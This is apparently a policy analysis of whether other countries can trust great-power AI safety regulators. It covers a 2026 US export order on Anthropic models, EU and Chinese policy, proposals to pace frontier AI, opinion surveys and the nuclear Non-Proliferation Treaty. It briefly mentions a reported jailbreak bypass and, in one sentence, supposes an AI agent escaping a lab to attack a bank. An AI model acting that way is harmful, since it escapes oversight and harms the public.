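These facts fit a security motive fairly well. Amazon had reported a real bypass, officials asked for a general shutdown before they restricted foreigners, and they ended the controls after a repair. Even the focus on nationality may have had a legal reason. Ten days earlier, Trump's executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing, so officials who wanted to stop a release quickly had few tools apart from export controls, which apply to foreigners. Anthropic does not seem to have introduced a nationality check before the controls ended, which also suggests that officials worried more about the jailbreak than about foreign users as such. The main problem with this reading is that a hostile user could apparently have got the same help from a Chinese model that anyone can download.

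People who suspected that the United States wanted an advantage could cite statements by its own officials. When the controls ended, Lutnick said the review had strengthened "America's leadership in AI", and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, praised an "America First" foundation (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). The refusal of a British exemption and the early return of Mythos 5 to American organisations also fit this suspicion.

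But the order was a poor way to gain an advantage. The administration had a programme to sell complete American AI systems abroad, with applications due on 30 June, and the sudden cut-off gave foreign buyers a reason not to buy them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, concluded in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that decision-makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. He also found it absurd to deny a model to Britain while allowing exports of advanced chips to China.

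The order may also have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it was challenging the "supply chain risk" label in court when the order arrived. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, had accused the company of "fear-mongering". A senior official told FOX Business that the company's "recklessness" and a loss of trust had led to the controls.

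But some evidence suggests the government wasn't simply pursuing a vendetta. Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped calm the dispute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the government lifted the controls while its legal fight with Anthropic continued. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 also suggest officials were worried about more than one company. Ball, who knew the administration from the inside, said he couldn't tell whether he was seeing an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

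The evidence fits a real security worry, made harder to resolve by a bad relationship, better than it fits a plan to hold foreigners back. That might not reassure Canada or Kenya. Trust depends partly on believing that a regulator considers your interests, and officials can neglect those interests without meaning harm. One official's stated aim was to protect the US government's systems until they were stronger. A hospital in Nairobi with the same vulnerable software would have had to wait for the US government to finish, and US officials did not have to consider whether the hospital was ready.

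### The European Union

Critics accuse the EU of exporting its rules and using them to protect its market. The AI Act applies to both European and foreign companies, so the EU bears some of the costs. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the requirements for the most capable models therefore fall mainly on foreign companies. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in 2026, it also eased the burden on its own companies, which suggests that it considers compliance costs when Europeans bear them.

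The Act does well on checkable reasons and access. Anyone can read the text, companies can challenge decisions in court, and a product that meets the published requirements can enter the market. This is much more predictable than a decision announced by letter on a Friday evening. The EU does worse on consultation. Foreign companies with offices in Brussels can lobby European lawmakers, but an African health ministry is unlikely to have had much influence on a law that may shape the products it buys.

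The suspicion of protectionism comes more from Europe's industrial policy. In early June 2026 the European Commission proposed measures to strengthen European chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* that Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies" on a single company or country. A foreign supplier could reasonably see the measures as an attempt to replace it. The American order of 12 June then made the risk of dependence look real, so the same measures could both protect European companies and keep hospitals there running.

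For most developing countries, which sell Europe very little AI, protectionism in Brussels is probably a smaller worry than rules that fit them poorly.

### China

China mostly offers other countries technology, so judging its motives requires a slightly different test. A generous offer can still give China influence, and the recipient has to ask what China will expect in return later.

Open-weight models are the best part of the offer, because Beijing can't withdraw a downloaded model and independent experts can test it. But having one model doesn't guarantee access to the next. A company that gives away a model forgoes some sales, although it also gains users and makes its American competitors' products harder to sell.

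Abdillahi lists other drawbacks. Chinese models can carry content controls that serve the Chinese state's interests, and some Chinese-built infrastructure has allegedly contained hidden access points. An African government that replaced an American supplier with a Chinese one would still depend on a foreign power.

China is less generous as a safety regulator, since its rules protect users at home but not a Kenyan who uses a downloaded Chinese model. This unequal protection doesn't keep the technology from Kenyans.

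Beijing's public arguments also serve its interests. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, delegates warned that a divided AI industry could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies (Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). That danger is real for poor countries, but the warning is also convenient for China, which wants the United States to end limits on its access to chips.

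### Proposals to pace frontier AI

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to slow AI development, followed by a more detailed one in November. Both plans raise the fear, expressed by Pakistan's foreign minister at the UN, that pacing could become a new form of gatekeeping.

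Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop. He thinks a pause is impractical, would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Instead, he proposes legislation with five elements:

- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders must test and audit them
- independent evaluators must work inside the companies
- a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors
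- governments must be able to control the pace of frontier development

The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for example by supporting rules that are too expensive for smaller competitors.

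Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would have classed any model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The concern is reasonable because companies train larger models every year, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover firms far behind the leaders. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could work if they applied only to true frontier companies.

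The charge is harder to sustain against the speed limit, a rule that makes each company wait before using its newest model for research. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has the most to lose from such a rule, unless its competitors must wait just as long. Amodei told critics in August that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026).

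Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a version of the speed limit to itself, but with a wait of only 14 days. The company therefore accepts some of the burden, though much less than it wants the law to impose on everyone. It has also begun to work with independent evaluators, which could eventually let outsiders check its reasons. Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits at about the same time as Amodei, but their support doesn't rule out regulatory capture, since all three companies might benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

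Sacks, who invests in AI, has interests too. He used the success of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July to argue for a hands-off approach, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). His complaint is mostly about American start-ups, and Pakistan would have no more influence over frontier AI than it has now if Congress dropped all of Amodei's proposals.

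### The gatekeeping argument

Applied to countries, the case against slowing frontier AI goes roughly like this:

1. A few companies in the United States and China control frontier AI.
2. A slowdown would let them keep the models, chips and customers they already have.
3. It would make catching up harder for everyone else.
4. The leading companies and their governments would decide when to slow down and when to speed up again.
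5. A slowdown would therefore turn a temporary lead into lasting control, even if its supporters sincerely feared an accident.

The first two premises are largely right. Leadership can change hands, as Kimi K3 showed when it beat American models on several tests, but so far it has moved between the same two countries. And under Amodei's speed limit, a company could presumably still sell its new model during the wait, so it would lose some research speed but keep its revenue.

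Whether the third premise holds depends on how the rule is designed. If the leaders had to wait 90 days and a Korean or Indian company well behind them did not, the gap would shrink. A limit that also covered newcomers could preserve the gap, and a limit combined with chip restrictions could widen it. Amodei's September plan combined pacing with continued export controls on China. China called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. That description is unfair to the safety case, but Beijing had grounds to see a strategic motive, because Amodei openly wants democracies to stay ahead.

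Those controls do not target Pakistan, but they could still hurt it if they made Chinese technology scarcer or more expensive, or if Washington extended them to countries it suspected of passing chips to China.

The fourth premise is the best supported. Under Amodei's plan, democratic governments and industry would manage the pace together, alongside talks between the United States and China. Amodei does not say how Kenya or Brazil, both democracies, would take part, and his plan has no obvious place for governments that are neither democratic nor Chinese. Karpf's question about who should set the pace therefore matters at least as much for these countries as for Americans.

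Supporters of a slowdown can reply that uncontrolled systems would also harm poorer countries, perhaps most of all. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could attack a bank in Accra as easily as one in New York, and low-income countries have very few teams that could respond. A virus designed with AI would spread fastest where hospitals are weakest. These countries would share the danger after receiving little of the profit, so they have good reason to want careful development even if they never build a frontier model.

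A slowdown would also have drawbacks for countries outside the major AI powers. If AI speeds up the discovery of a malaria vaccine, a delay could lead to more deaths in countries with malaria. Amodei opposes a pause partly because it would slow progress in medicine and poverty reduction. However, today's models would remain available during a pause of a few months, and they could already do far more in most poor countries' schools and clinics than they do now.

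The reply gives poorer countries a strong reason to support limits on the most dangerous development, but not to accept whoever offers to impose them. The gatekeeping argument is much stronger against chip restrictions and a small group's exclusive right to decide than against slower development.

### Does conduct change minds?

The fourth premise of the case for earning trust is that a regulator's conduct affects how others judge its motives. The alternative is that countries interpret whatever it does according to their existing loyalties and grievances.

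The June order offers some evidence that allies judge America's motives by its conduct and not only out of loyalty. Politicians in Britain, Canada and France, which are among America's oldest allies, discussed the order as proof that depending on American AI was dangerous, rather than accepting the security explanation. In India, where far more people trust the United States than China to regulate AI, some people responded to the shutdown by recommending Chinese models.

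But for many of these governments, the order mostly confirmed what they already believed. The EU had announced its programme for technological independence earlier in June, and Canada had published a strategy with similar aims in the week before the order. By Kerry's count, 46 countries were already paying for about 135 sovereign AI projects. Virkkunen called the cut-off "another wake-up call", and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used it to repeat his usual advice against relying on one option.

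Americans also interpreted the same events differently. Anthropic's critics thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was, while critics of the administration suspected revenge. The LawAI institute complained that much of the online debate had turned into speculation about motives and personalities. The government had made few facts public, and people probably rely more on loyalty when they can't check them.

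An earlier episode suggests that good conduct may repair trust only slowly. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. President Barack Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. His administration later declassified many documents, appointed an independent review board and added safeguards for foreigners. But distrust continued, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

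The reforms in Kerry's example may still have had some effect. The court was judging whether American law protected Europeans well enough, not how Europeans felt about the United States, and it may have found the safeguards too weak. Distrust might also have been worse without the reforms. Still, several years of reform did not undo the damage that one leak did within days.

Nobody has measured opinion of American AI regulators before and after the June order. Pew's surveys suggest that such opinion depends on prior loyalties, while experiments on international organisations suggest that it depends on conduct. Neither shows how a minister in Nairobi or Ottawa would respond to a regulator that had behaved badly in June and well for the following year.

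On this evidence, the fourth premise is partly right. Bad conduct can quickly make even friendly governments more suspicious, especially when it confirms an existing fear. There is much less evidence that good conduct can win over a government that starts out hostile. Suspicion does not always end cooperation. India joined an American-led technology pact in February, lost access to the American models in June, and signed another declaration with Washington in November.

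## Whether trust changes the acceptance and adoption of rules

A regulator's reputation matters for AI safety only if it changes what other countries do with its rules. The third premise of the argument for earning trust is that it does, because states decide how to respond to a rule partly by the motives they see behind it. Experiments on citizens can test part of this well, since researchers can change one feature of a rule and keep the rest the same, but citizens don't ratify treaties or inspect data centres. What governments do is more relevant but harder to interpret, because a government that suspects a rule's motive usually has other reasons to dislike it.

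### Which rules people choose

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested which features of an AI rule win public support. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults online in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the random variation lets researchers measure how much each feature affects people's choices.

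Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at it about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56% to 44%). On average they also preferred government to firms and international rules to national ones, but these effects were about a quarter as large and varied by country.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | International or national |
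|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

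Only the publics of the two major AI powers did not favour international rules. In Brazil, India and South Africa, a government that signed an international safety rule would probably have public support, at least in principle. Brazilians' slight preference for firms may reflect doubts about their own state. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private regulators where governments seem less able to handle complex technology.

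The results for developing countries are less certain than the sample sizes suggest. The online panels in India and South Africa included few people with little education, so the pollsters gave some of these people's answers more than 16 times the average weight. Fewer than half of the Indian respondents passed a check that they were reading the questions, although the overall results changed little when the researchers left out everyone who failed.

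Officials may also think differently from the public. The effect of a safety objective was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. The first group probably resembles senior civil servants more closely.

The experiment told people the objective of the proposed rules and gave them no reason to suspect a different motive. No foreign power appeared in the proposals, so people did not have to consider whether "safety" was an excuse for protecting American companies.

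### Who is behind the rule

Another experiment did specify who would write the rules. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between June and August 2024. Their proposals for global AI rules varied in the number of participating countries, the strength of enforcement, the problem addressed and who led the drafting. The leader was the UN, the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together. Respondents across the six countries preferred the UN as leader.

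The same rule can therefore gain or lose support depending on which country or organization it is attributed to. Gallego and colleagues thought people might see the United States and China as self-serving, which would be a judgement about motive. But someone could also prefer the UN because it includes their own country, or because they dislike the alternatives.

Americans are fairly open to shared control of advanced AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults from March and April 2025. Of these, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. Asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Of those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a public-private one.

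This survey varied only the order of the options, so it can't show what caused people's preferences. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher. For each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, their odds of choosing the US government were about 14% higher. Rivalry with China may therefore make Americans less willing to share control. However, the question was about who should run the systems, and people might want someone else to regulate them.

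An experiment about a court gives clearer evidence that a rival's involvement can damage an institution. Han and Li (2024), in *Erosion of International Organizations' Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry*, told 1,451 Americans about an imaginary case at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Another country had sued the United States, the judges had split 7–7, and the court's president had cast the deciding vote against the United States. Some people learned nothing about the president's nationality, while others learned that the president came from China or one of five other countries.

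The Chinese judge lowered Americans' rating of the court's legitimacy by 7.4 points on a 100-point scale. No other nationality, including Russian, had a detectable effect, but fewer people saw each of those judges, so the survey could have missed a small one. The researchers found a similar drop in a second American survey in April 2021. But when 667 people in the United Kingdom read about a case against their own country, the Chinese judge made no difference, even though British opinion of China was also poor.

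Only the judge's nationality changed, so Americans were reacting to who had decided the case. Those who read about the Chinese judge also tended to find the ruling less fair and the court less democratic, which is consistent with suspicion of the judge's motives. The British result suggests that this suspicion may depend on direct rivalry. If so, we can infer little from the American reaction about how Ghanaians would respond to a Chinese official at an AI safety agency.

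Arias and Hulvey (2024), in *China's Leadership of IOs*, ran a similar experiment in Brazil and France, neither of which is a superpower. Respondents considered the UN less legitimate under Chinese leadership and, to the researchers' surprise, under American leadership too. This suggests that people worry about control by any great power. The worry may be exaggerated, because Arias and Hulvey found little sign in 12,481 projects at 11 international organisations that Chinese heads had steered benefits towards China's partners. An AI agency with an American or Chinese director might therefore lose public support abroad even if the director behaved impartially.

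### Power, purpose and a say in decisions

People also judge an institution by its design. In *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) described imaginary international organisations to 2,044 Germans and 2,048 Americans in May 2019. They varied each organisation's authority (its power over member countries), purpose, procedures and results. Respondents rated their confidence in the organisation from 1 to 9. The table shows how some of the changes affected the average rating.

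| Change in the organisation | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive instead of limited power over members | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Promotes free trade instead of peace and security | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| Combats climate change instead of ensuring peace and security | −0.31 | No clear effect |
| Makes decisions in public instead of confidentially | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| Gives citizens a say instead of only powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 |
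| Benefits all countries equally instead of some more than others | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| Solves most important problems instead of few | +0.29 | +0.39 |

Each effect is small on a nine-point scale, but the combined effect is larger. Between the least and most popular designs, predicted confidence rose from about 4.3 to 6 in the United States and from 4.2 to 5.9 in Germany. In an earlier version of the work, *Effects of Institutional Legitimation in International Organizations on Popular Legitimacy* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2022), the effects did not vary with people's confidence in government. This suggests that the responses did not just reflect how people felt about their own leaders.

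In the experiment, who had a say affected support more than how much power the organisation had. An AI inspectorate might therefore lose more support by being run by a few governments than by having strong powers. But the experiment was run in Germany and the United States, which usually have a say already, so it doesn't show how people feel in countries that don't.

There is some evidence that people in weaker countries are more open to outside authority. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports a survey of more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. With each country weighted equally, most people rejected a world government described without further details, but clear majorities favoured one described as democratic or as focused on global problems such as climate change. Support was generally stronger in poorer and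 less powerful countries, and the United States was the only country where no version won a majority. Approving of an idea in a survey does not commit anyone to accepting it in practice, but people in weak states do not seem to reject foreign rules simply because they come from outside.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments varied an AI regulator's motive, and no published study appears to have done so in a developing country. Researchers could show Kenyans the same testing rule, from the same American agency and at the same cost to Kenya. They could tell half that internal documents showed the agency feared accidents, and the other half that the documents showed it planned to protect American companies. If both groups supported the rule equally, the third premise would look doubtful, at least for the public.

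Running the experiment on officials would be better, because the premise is about what states do. A seven-point drop in a court's approval may never affect a minister's decision, especially in a country where few voters have heard of the court. The existing studies make it plausible that suspicion affects support for AI rules, but they can't show that it affects adoption.

### The Brussels effect and AI

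EU rules often spread without much sign that other countries trust the EU's motives. Companies follow the rules outside Europe too, and foreign legislatures pass similar laws, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Legislatures sometimes do this because companies that already comply want their local competitors to face the same costs.

A company's compliance with foreign rules can benefit people in a country without any decision by their government. If a developer tests its model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the EU's AI Act, a bank in Nairobi that uses the model benefits even if Kenyan officials distrust EU regulators. This works best for duties that affect how a company trains a model, because few developers would train a second one for the rest of the world. Companies can much more easily vary labels, complaint procedures and release dates by country. In 2024, Meta withheld from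 the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. People outside Europe may therefore not receive the EU's protections for individual users, even if they benefit from its safety tests.

Legislatures have to choose how to regulate AI, and those of South Korea, Brazil and Vietnam have all drawn on the European approach, which sorts AI uses by risk and sets stricter requirements for riskier ones.

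| Law or bill | Similar to the EU's AI Act | Weaker than or missing from the EU's version | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care, hiring and loans; labels for AI-generated content; safety duties for very large models | No list of banned uses; fines of at most 30 million won, about $20,000 | Extensive state support for the AI industry |
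| Brazil's Bill 2338, which the Senate passed in December 2024 | Bans on some uses; duties for high-risk systems; rights for people affected by AI decisions | Fines of at most 50 million reais, about $9 million, per violation | Payment for copyright holders whose work companies use to train AI |
| Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026 | Risk categories; checks on high-risk systems; labels for AI-generated content | A much shorter text that leaves more to government decrees | A national fund for AI development |

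The EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for using AI in a banned way. South Korea's maximum fine is negligible for a large developer, and its government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea also set the computing threshold for its safety duties at ten times the EU's. These choices fit the government's aim of making South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. Korean legislators had introduced AI bills since 2020, before the European Commission proposed its Act, so the Korean law is not simply a copy.

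Brazil's bill is closer to the European model. A commission of legal experts prepared the first version in 2022 after studying foreign laws, including the EU's proposal. The text then changed in response to domestic politics. Senators removed social media algorithms from the list of high-risk systems after opposition members warned of censorship. Musicians and writers campaigned for the copyright payments. The Chamber of Deputies was still considering the bill a year after the Senate vote.

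Vietnam's law combines European risk categories with the aims of a one-party state that wants both a domestic AI industry and control over it. The law leaves details to decrees, which lets the government adjust the rules quickly but makes companies and citizens less certain how officials will apply them.

Public trust in the EU doesn't explain the pattern of adoption. Few Brazilians told Pew that they trusted the EU to regulate AI, yet Brazil's Senate passed the bill that most resembles the AI Act. Legislators seem to have treated the Act as a useful draft, keeping what suited them. Brazilian officials may trust the EU more than the public does, but they didn't need that trust to read the text and judge whether a duty to assess hiring software made sense, whatever the EU's aims were.

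### Markets, pressure and capacity

Market access is a better explanation for why companies follow EU rules than for why parliaments copy them. A Korean company that sells hiring software in Germany has to comply with the AI Act whether or not South Korea has a similar law. The EU's data protection rules give foreign governments a stronger reason to copy them, because the European Commission can declare another country's protections "adequate" and let personal data flow there freely. The AI Act offers no such status, though a similar law at home can still save exporters some duplicate work.

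Pressure from a great power can make a government change its plans whether or not it trusts that power. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That November, South Korea promised in a joint statement on trade with the United States that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies.

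These cases are mostly about stopping a country's own digital rules, but a great power could use the same pressure to make a country adopt a foreign rule. If the United States threatened Vietnam with high tariffs unless it tested frontier models, Vietnam might pass a testing law while suspecting that the demand was meant to protect American companies. The third premise could still hold for later decisions. A government that gives in may look for other suppliers or enforce the law weakly once the threat has passed.

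Some failures to implement rules look like distrust but result from a lack of administrative capacity. Many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. Their own governments had helped to write the law, so suspicion of a hidden foreign motive is an unlikely reason. If Germany and other rich states can struggle to staff an AI regulator, a country like Malawi might fail to enforce a rule because it has nobody to do the work.

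Trust could still matter under all three explanations, but its effect is hard to isolate because rules that seem to have suspect motives often also threaten a country's trade or local companies. The Korean and Vietnamese AI laws have each been in force for less than a year, so they provide little evidence about enforcement. The history of nuclear weapons provides evidence over a longer period.

### The bargain in the nuclear treaty

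The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire such weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for cooperation in developing it. All members, including the nuclear powers, also agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

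India had called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons but refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It objected that the treaty imposed strict duties on countries without nuclear weapons and only vague ones on those that had them. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh later described the arrangement as "nuclear apartheid". The complaint about gatekeeping in AI is similar.

India's refusal is weaker evidence for the third premise than it looks, because India also had an unusually strong security reason to refuse. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and the treaty would have let China keep its bomb while India gave up the option of building one. Mexico has also complained for decades that the nuclear powers are too slow to disarm, yet it ratified the treaty in 1969. Mexico had no nuclear-armed rival on its border, so the same unfairness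 did much less harm to its security.

Almost every other state eventually joined, and the treaty now has about 190 members. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many members objected to the unequal terms but had good reasons to accept them, because the treaty made their neighbours less likely to build nuclear weapons and made it easier to buy reactors and fuel. Some also faced pressure, such as South Korea, which ratified in 1975 when the United States was pushing it to give up its weapons ambitions.

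So a rule that many governments consider unfair can still attract nearly all of them. This is strong evidence against the idea that countries must trust the motives of a treaty's sponsors before they sign. Trust may still matter, though, because the nuclear powers wanted more from countries than membership.

#### Resistance to stricter inspections

After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspections had focused on the nuclear material that governments declared. In 1997, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a model for a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol. It requires governments to provide more information and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Joining is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought one into force, but some with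 significant nuclear programmes have refused.

Brazil is the most useful case for the third premise. It joined the NPT in 1998, but said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil thus linked its refusal of a new safety measure to other countries' failure to keep their side of an earlier bargain. This is a complaint about integrity, and trust depends partly on believing that the other party has it.

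Brazil had practical reasons too. It wanted to protect its uranium enrichment technology, and in 2004 it limited inspectors' view of the machines at its Resende plant. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. But since 1991, Brazil and Argentina have run a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' nuclear material. Brazil accepted outside inspectors when it helped to direct them and its neighbour faced the same checks, although those checks are also less intrusive than the ones the Additional Protocol requires.

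The nuclear record therefore gives the third premise some support, mainly for later and more intrusive demands. Distrust didn't stop Brazil from joining the treaty, but Brazil's sense that a promise had been broken probably made it less willing to accept further demands. But most countries accepted the stricter inspections, and Brazil might have refused them anyway for reasons of secrecy.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

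A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, because a very large training run needs many thousands of them. Under a treaty, inspectors could monitor large data centres much as they monitor enrichment plants, but they could not account for every copy of an open-weight model.

The NPT could also offer countries a benefit, nuclear power, that was partly separate from the danger. A country can run a reactor without building a bomb, although some of the technology overlaps. With AI, the same general-purpose model may help a chemist develop a medicine and a criminal make a poison. That makes it harder to promise countries full access to the benefits while withholding the dangerous abilities, so they have more reason to suspect that a safety limit will also hold back their economies.

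States also have less to gain from their neighbours' restraint on AI than on nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil were each safer if the other had no nuclear weapons, but Kenya would gain little if Tanzania promised not to train a frontier model, since neither is close to doing so. Kenya's main interest is in what companies in California and Hangzhou do. An agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which asks most countries to give something up, would not address that interest.

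Despite the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the NPT together and pressed their allies to join. On AI, the United States and China have agreed only to hold further talks and to have a channel for incidents. A country that refused an American AI rule today could turn to China for technology, and China might reward it for refusing. The NPT also used a fixed date to separate nuclear-weapon states from the rest, while an AI treaty would have to keep changing its technical thresholds as models improved. Each change would give countries another reason to ask whom it was meant to protect.

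Most of these differences make it risky to assume that countries would join an unfair AI treaty as they joined the NPT. Governments would find it easier to act on their suspicions because joining would bring fewer security benefits, they could turn to another supplier, and the pressure on them would be less united. Trust might therefore matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, although this is an inference from the differences and no one has measured it.

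### Signing, legislating and enforcing

Governments can support a rule at one stage and neglect it at the next, so no single test can show whether trust affects adoption.

Signing an agreement usually takes the least trust. Even enemies could endorse the New Delhi declaration, because it imposed no obligations. A binding treaty can also attract governments that doubt its sponsors, as the NPT did, if it offers them security or technology. A government's view of the sponsors' motives is more likely to matter when signing would close off an important option. Its interests are also most at stake then, so it is hard to attribute India's refusal of the NPT to distrust or interests alone.

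Governments can adapt a foreign rule when they turn it into law, so they have less need to trust whoever wrote it. South Korea could set lower fines than the EU, and Vietnam could leave details to decrees. Domestic industry, legal expertise and lobbying appear to explain these choices better than opinions of the EU. Trust may matter more when a law lets a foreign body keep making decisions. A government can assess a list of high-risk uses before copying it, but if it agrees to accept every future safety certificate from an American agency automatically, it has to trust the officials who will issue them.

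Enforcement depends first on capacity, because a regulator without engineers can't inspect a model, however much it trusts the rule. But a government that has the staff also has the most freedom to enforce a rule weakly without anyone noticing. It can inspect rarely, accept a company's word or not report an accident. Foreign powers can threaten a country that openly refuses to sign an agreement, but it is much harder for them to punish one for withholding information they don't know exists.

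For this reason, the third premise is most plausible for the parts of a safety rule that rely on voluntary disclosure. Suppose Ghana's cybersecurity agency discovers that an American model has helped criminals break into a bank. If the agency expects the US government to get the model fixed, it has reason to report the attack quickly. If it expects the US government to cut off Ghana's access to the model, it may stay silent, even though Ghana has signed the agreement and made reporting a legal duty. Ghana might also withhold the report from a regulator it trusted, to avoid embarrassment or protect the bank's customers.

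So far, this argument rests more on incentives than on an observed pattern. To test it, researchers would need to compare countries with similar capacity and similar dependence on American technology, and check whether those that trusted the receiving regulator reported more incidents. The participants in November's Paris declaration have promised to share warnings about serious incidents. If they publish enough of their records, researchers could eventually make this comparison.

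## Terms that could make safety rules acceptable to countries that did not write them

A cybersecurity agency in Ghana would have more reason to report an AI-assisted attack if the American government had promised in advance to get the model fixed, and not to cut Ghana off from it. A great power can attach promises like this to a safety rule. Governments and researchers have proposed five kinds:

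- a share in drafting the rule
- independent evaluation that other states can check
- guaranteed access to models once users meet the safeguards
- money and skills for national regulators
- recognition of different national rules that reach the same safety result

Some of these terms are already on the UN's agenda. At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica, the framework would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country apply it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop it within a year. But he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

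### A share in drafting

A country that helps write a rule can object to the clauses that would hurt it, and it learns why other governments want the rest. Taking part mainly affects its view of the regulator's goodwill. It also affects the rule's legitimacy, because a government can more easily defend a rule at home if its own diplomats helped write it.

In 2026, Barbados, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa asked for a share in writing the rules. So far, developing countries have had more success in joining discussions than in drafting rules. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. But the Dialogue produced no negotiated text, so they had nothing to draft.

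More participants could slow urgent decisions. If the US Commerce Department had needed the consent of even 20 governments before it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, a truly dangerous model might have stayed online for weeks.

Governments can avoid much of this delay by agreeing on emergency powers beforehand. They could, for example, let a regulator act alone for 30 days and require a wider group to approve any extension. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a useful procedure for less urgent changes. Its members try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, provided that the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The change then binds every member without another round of ratification.

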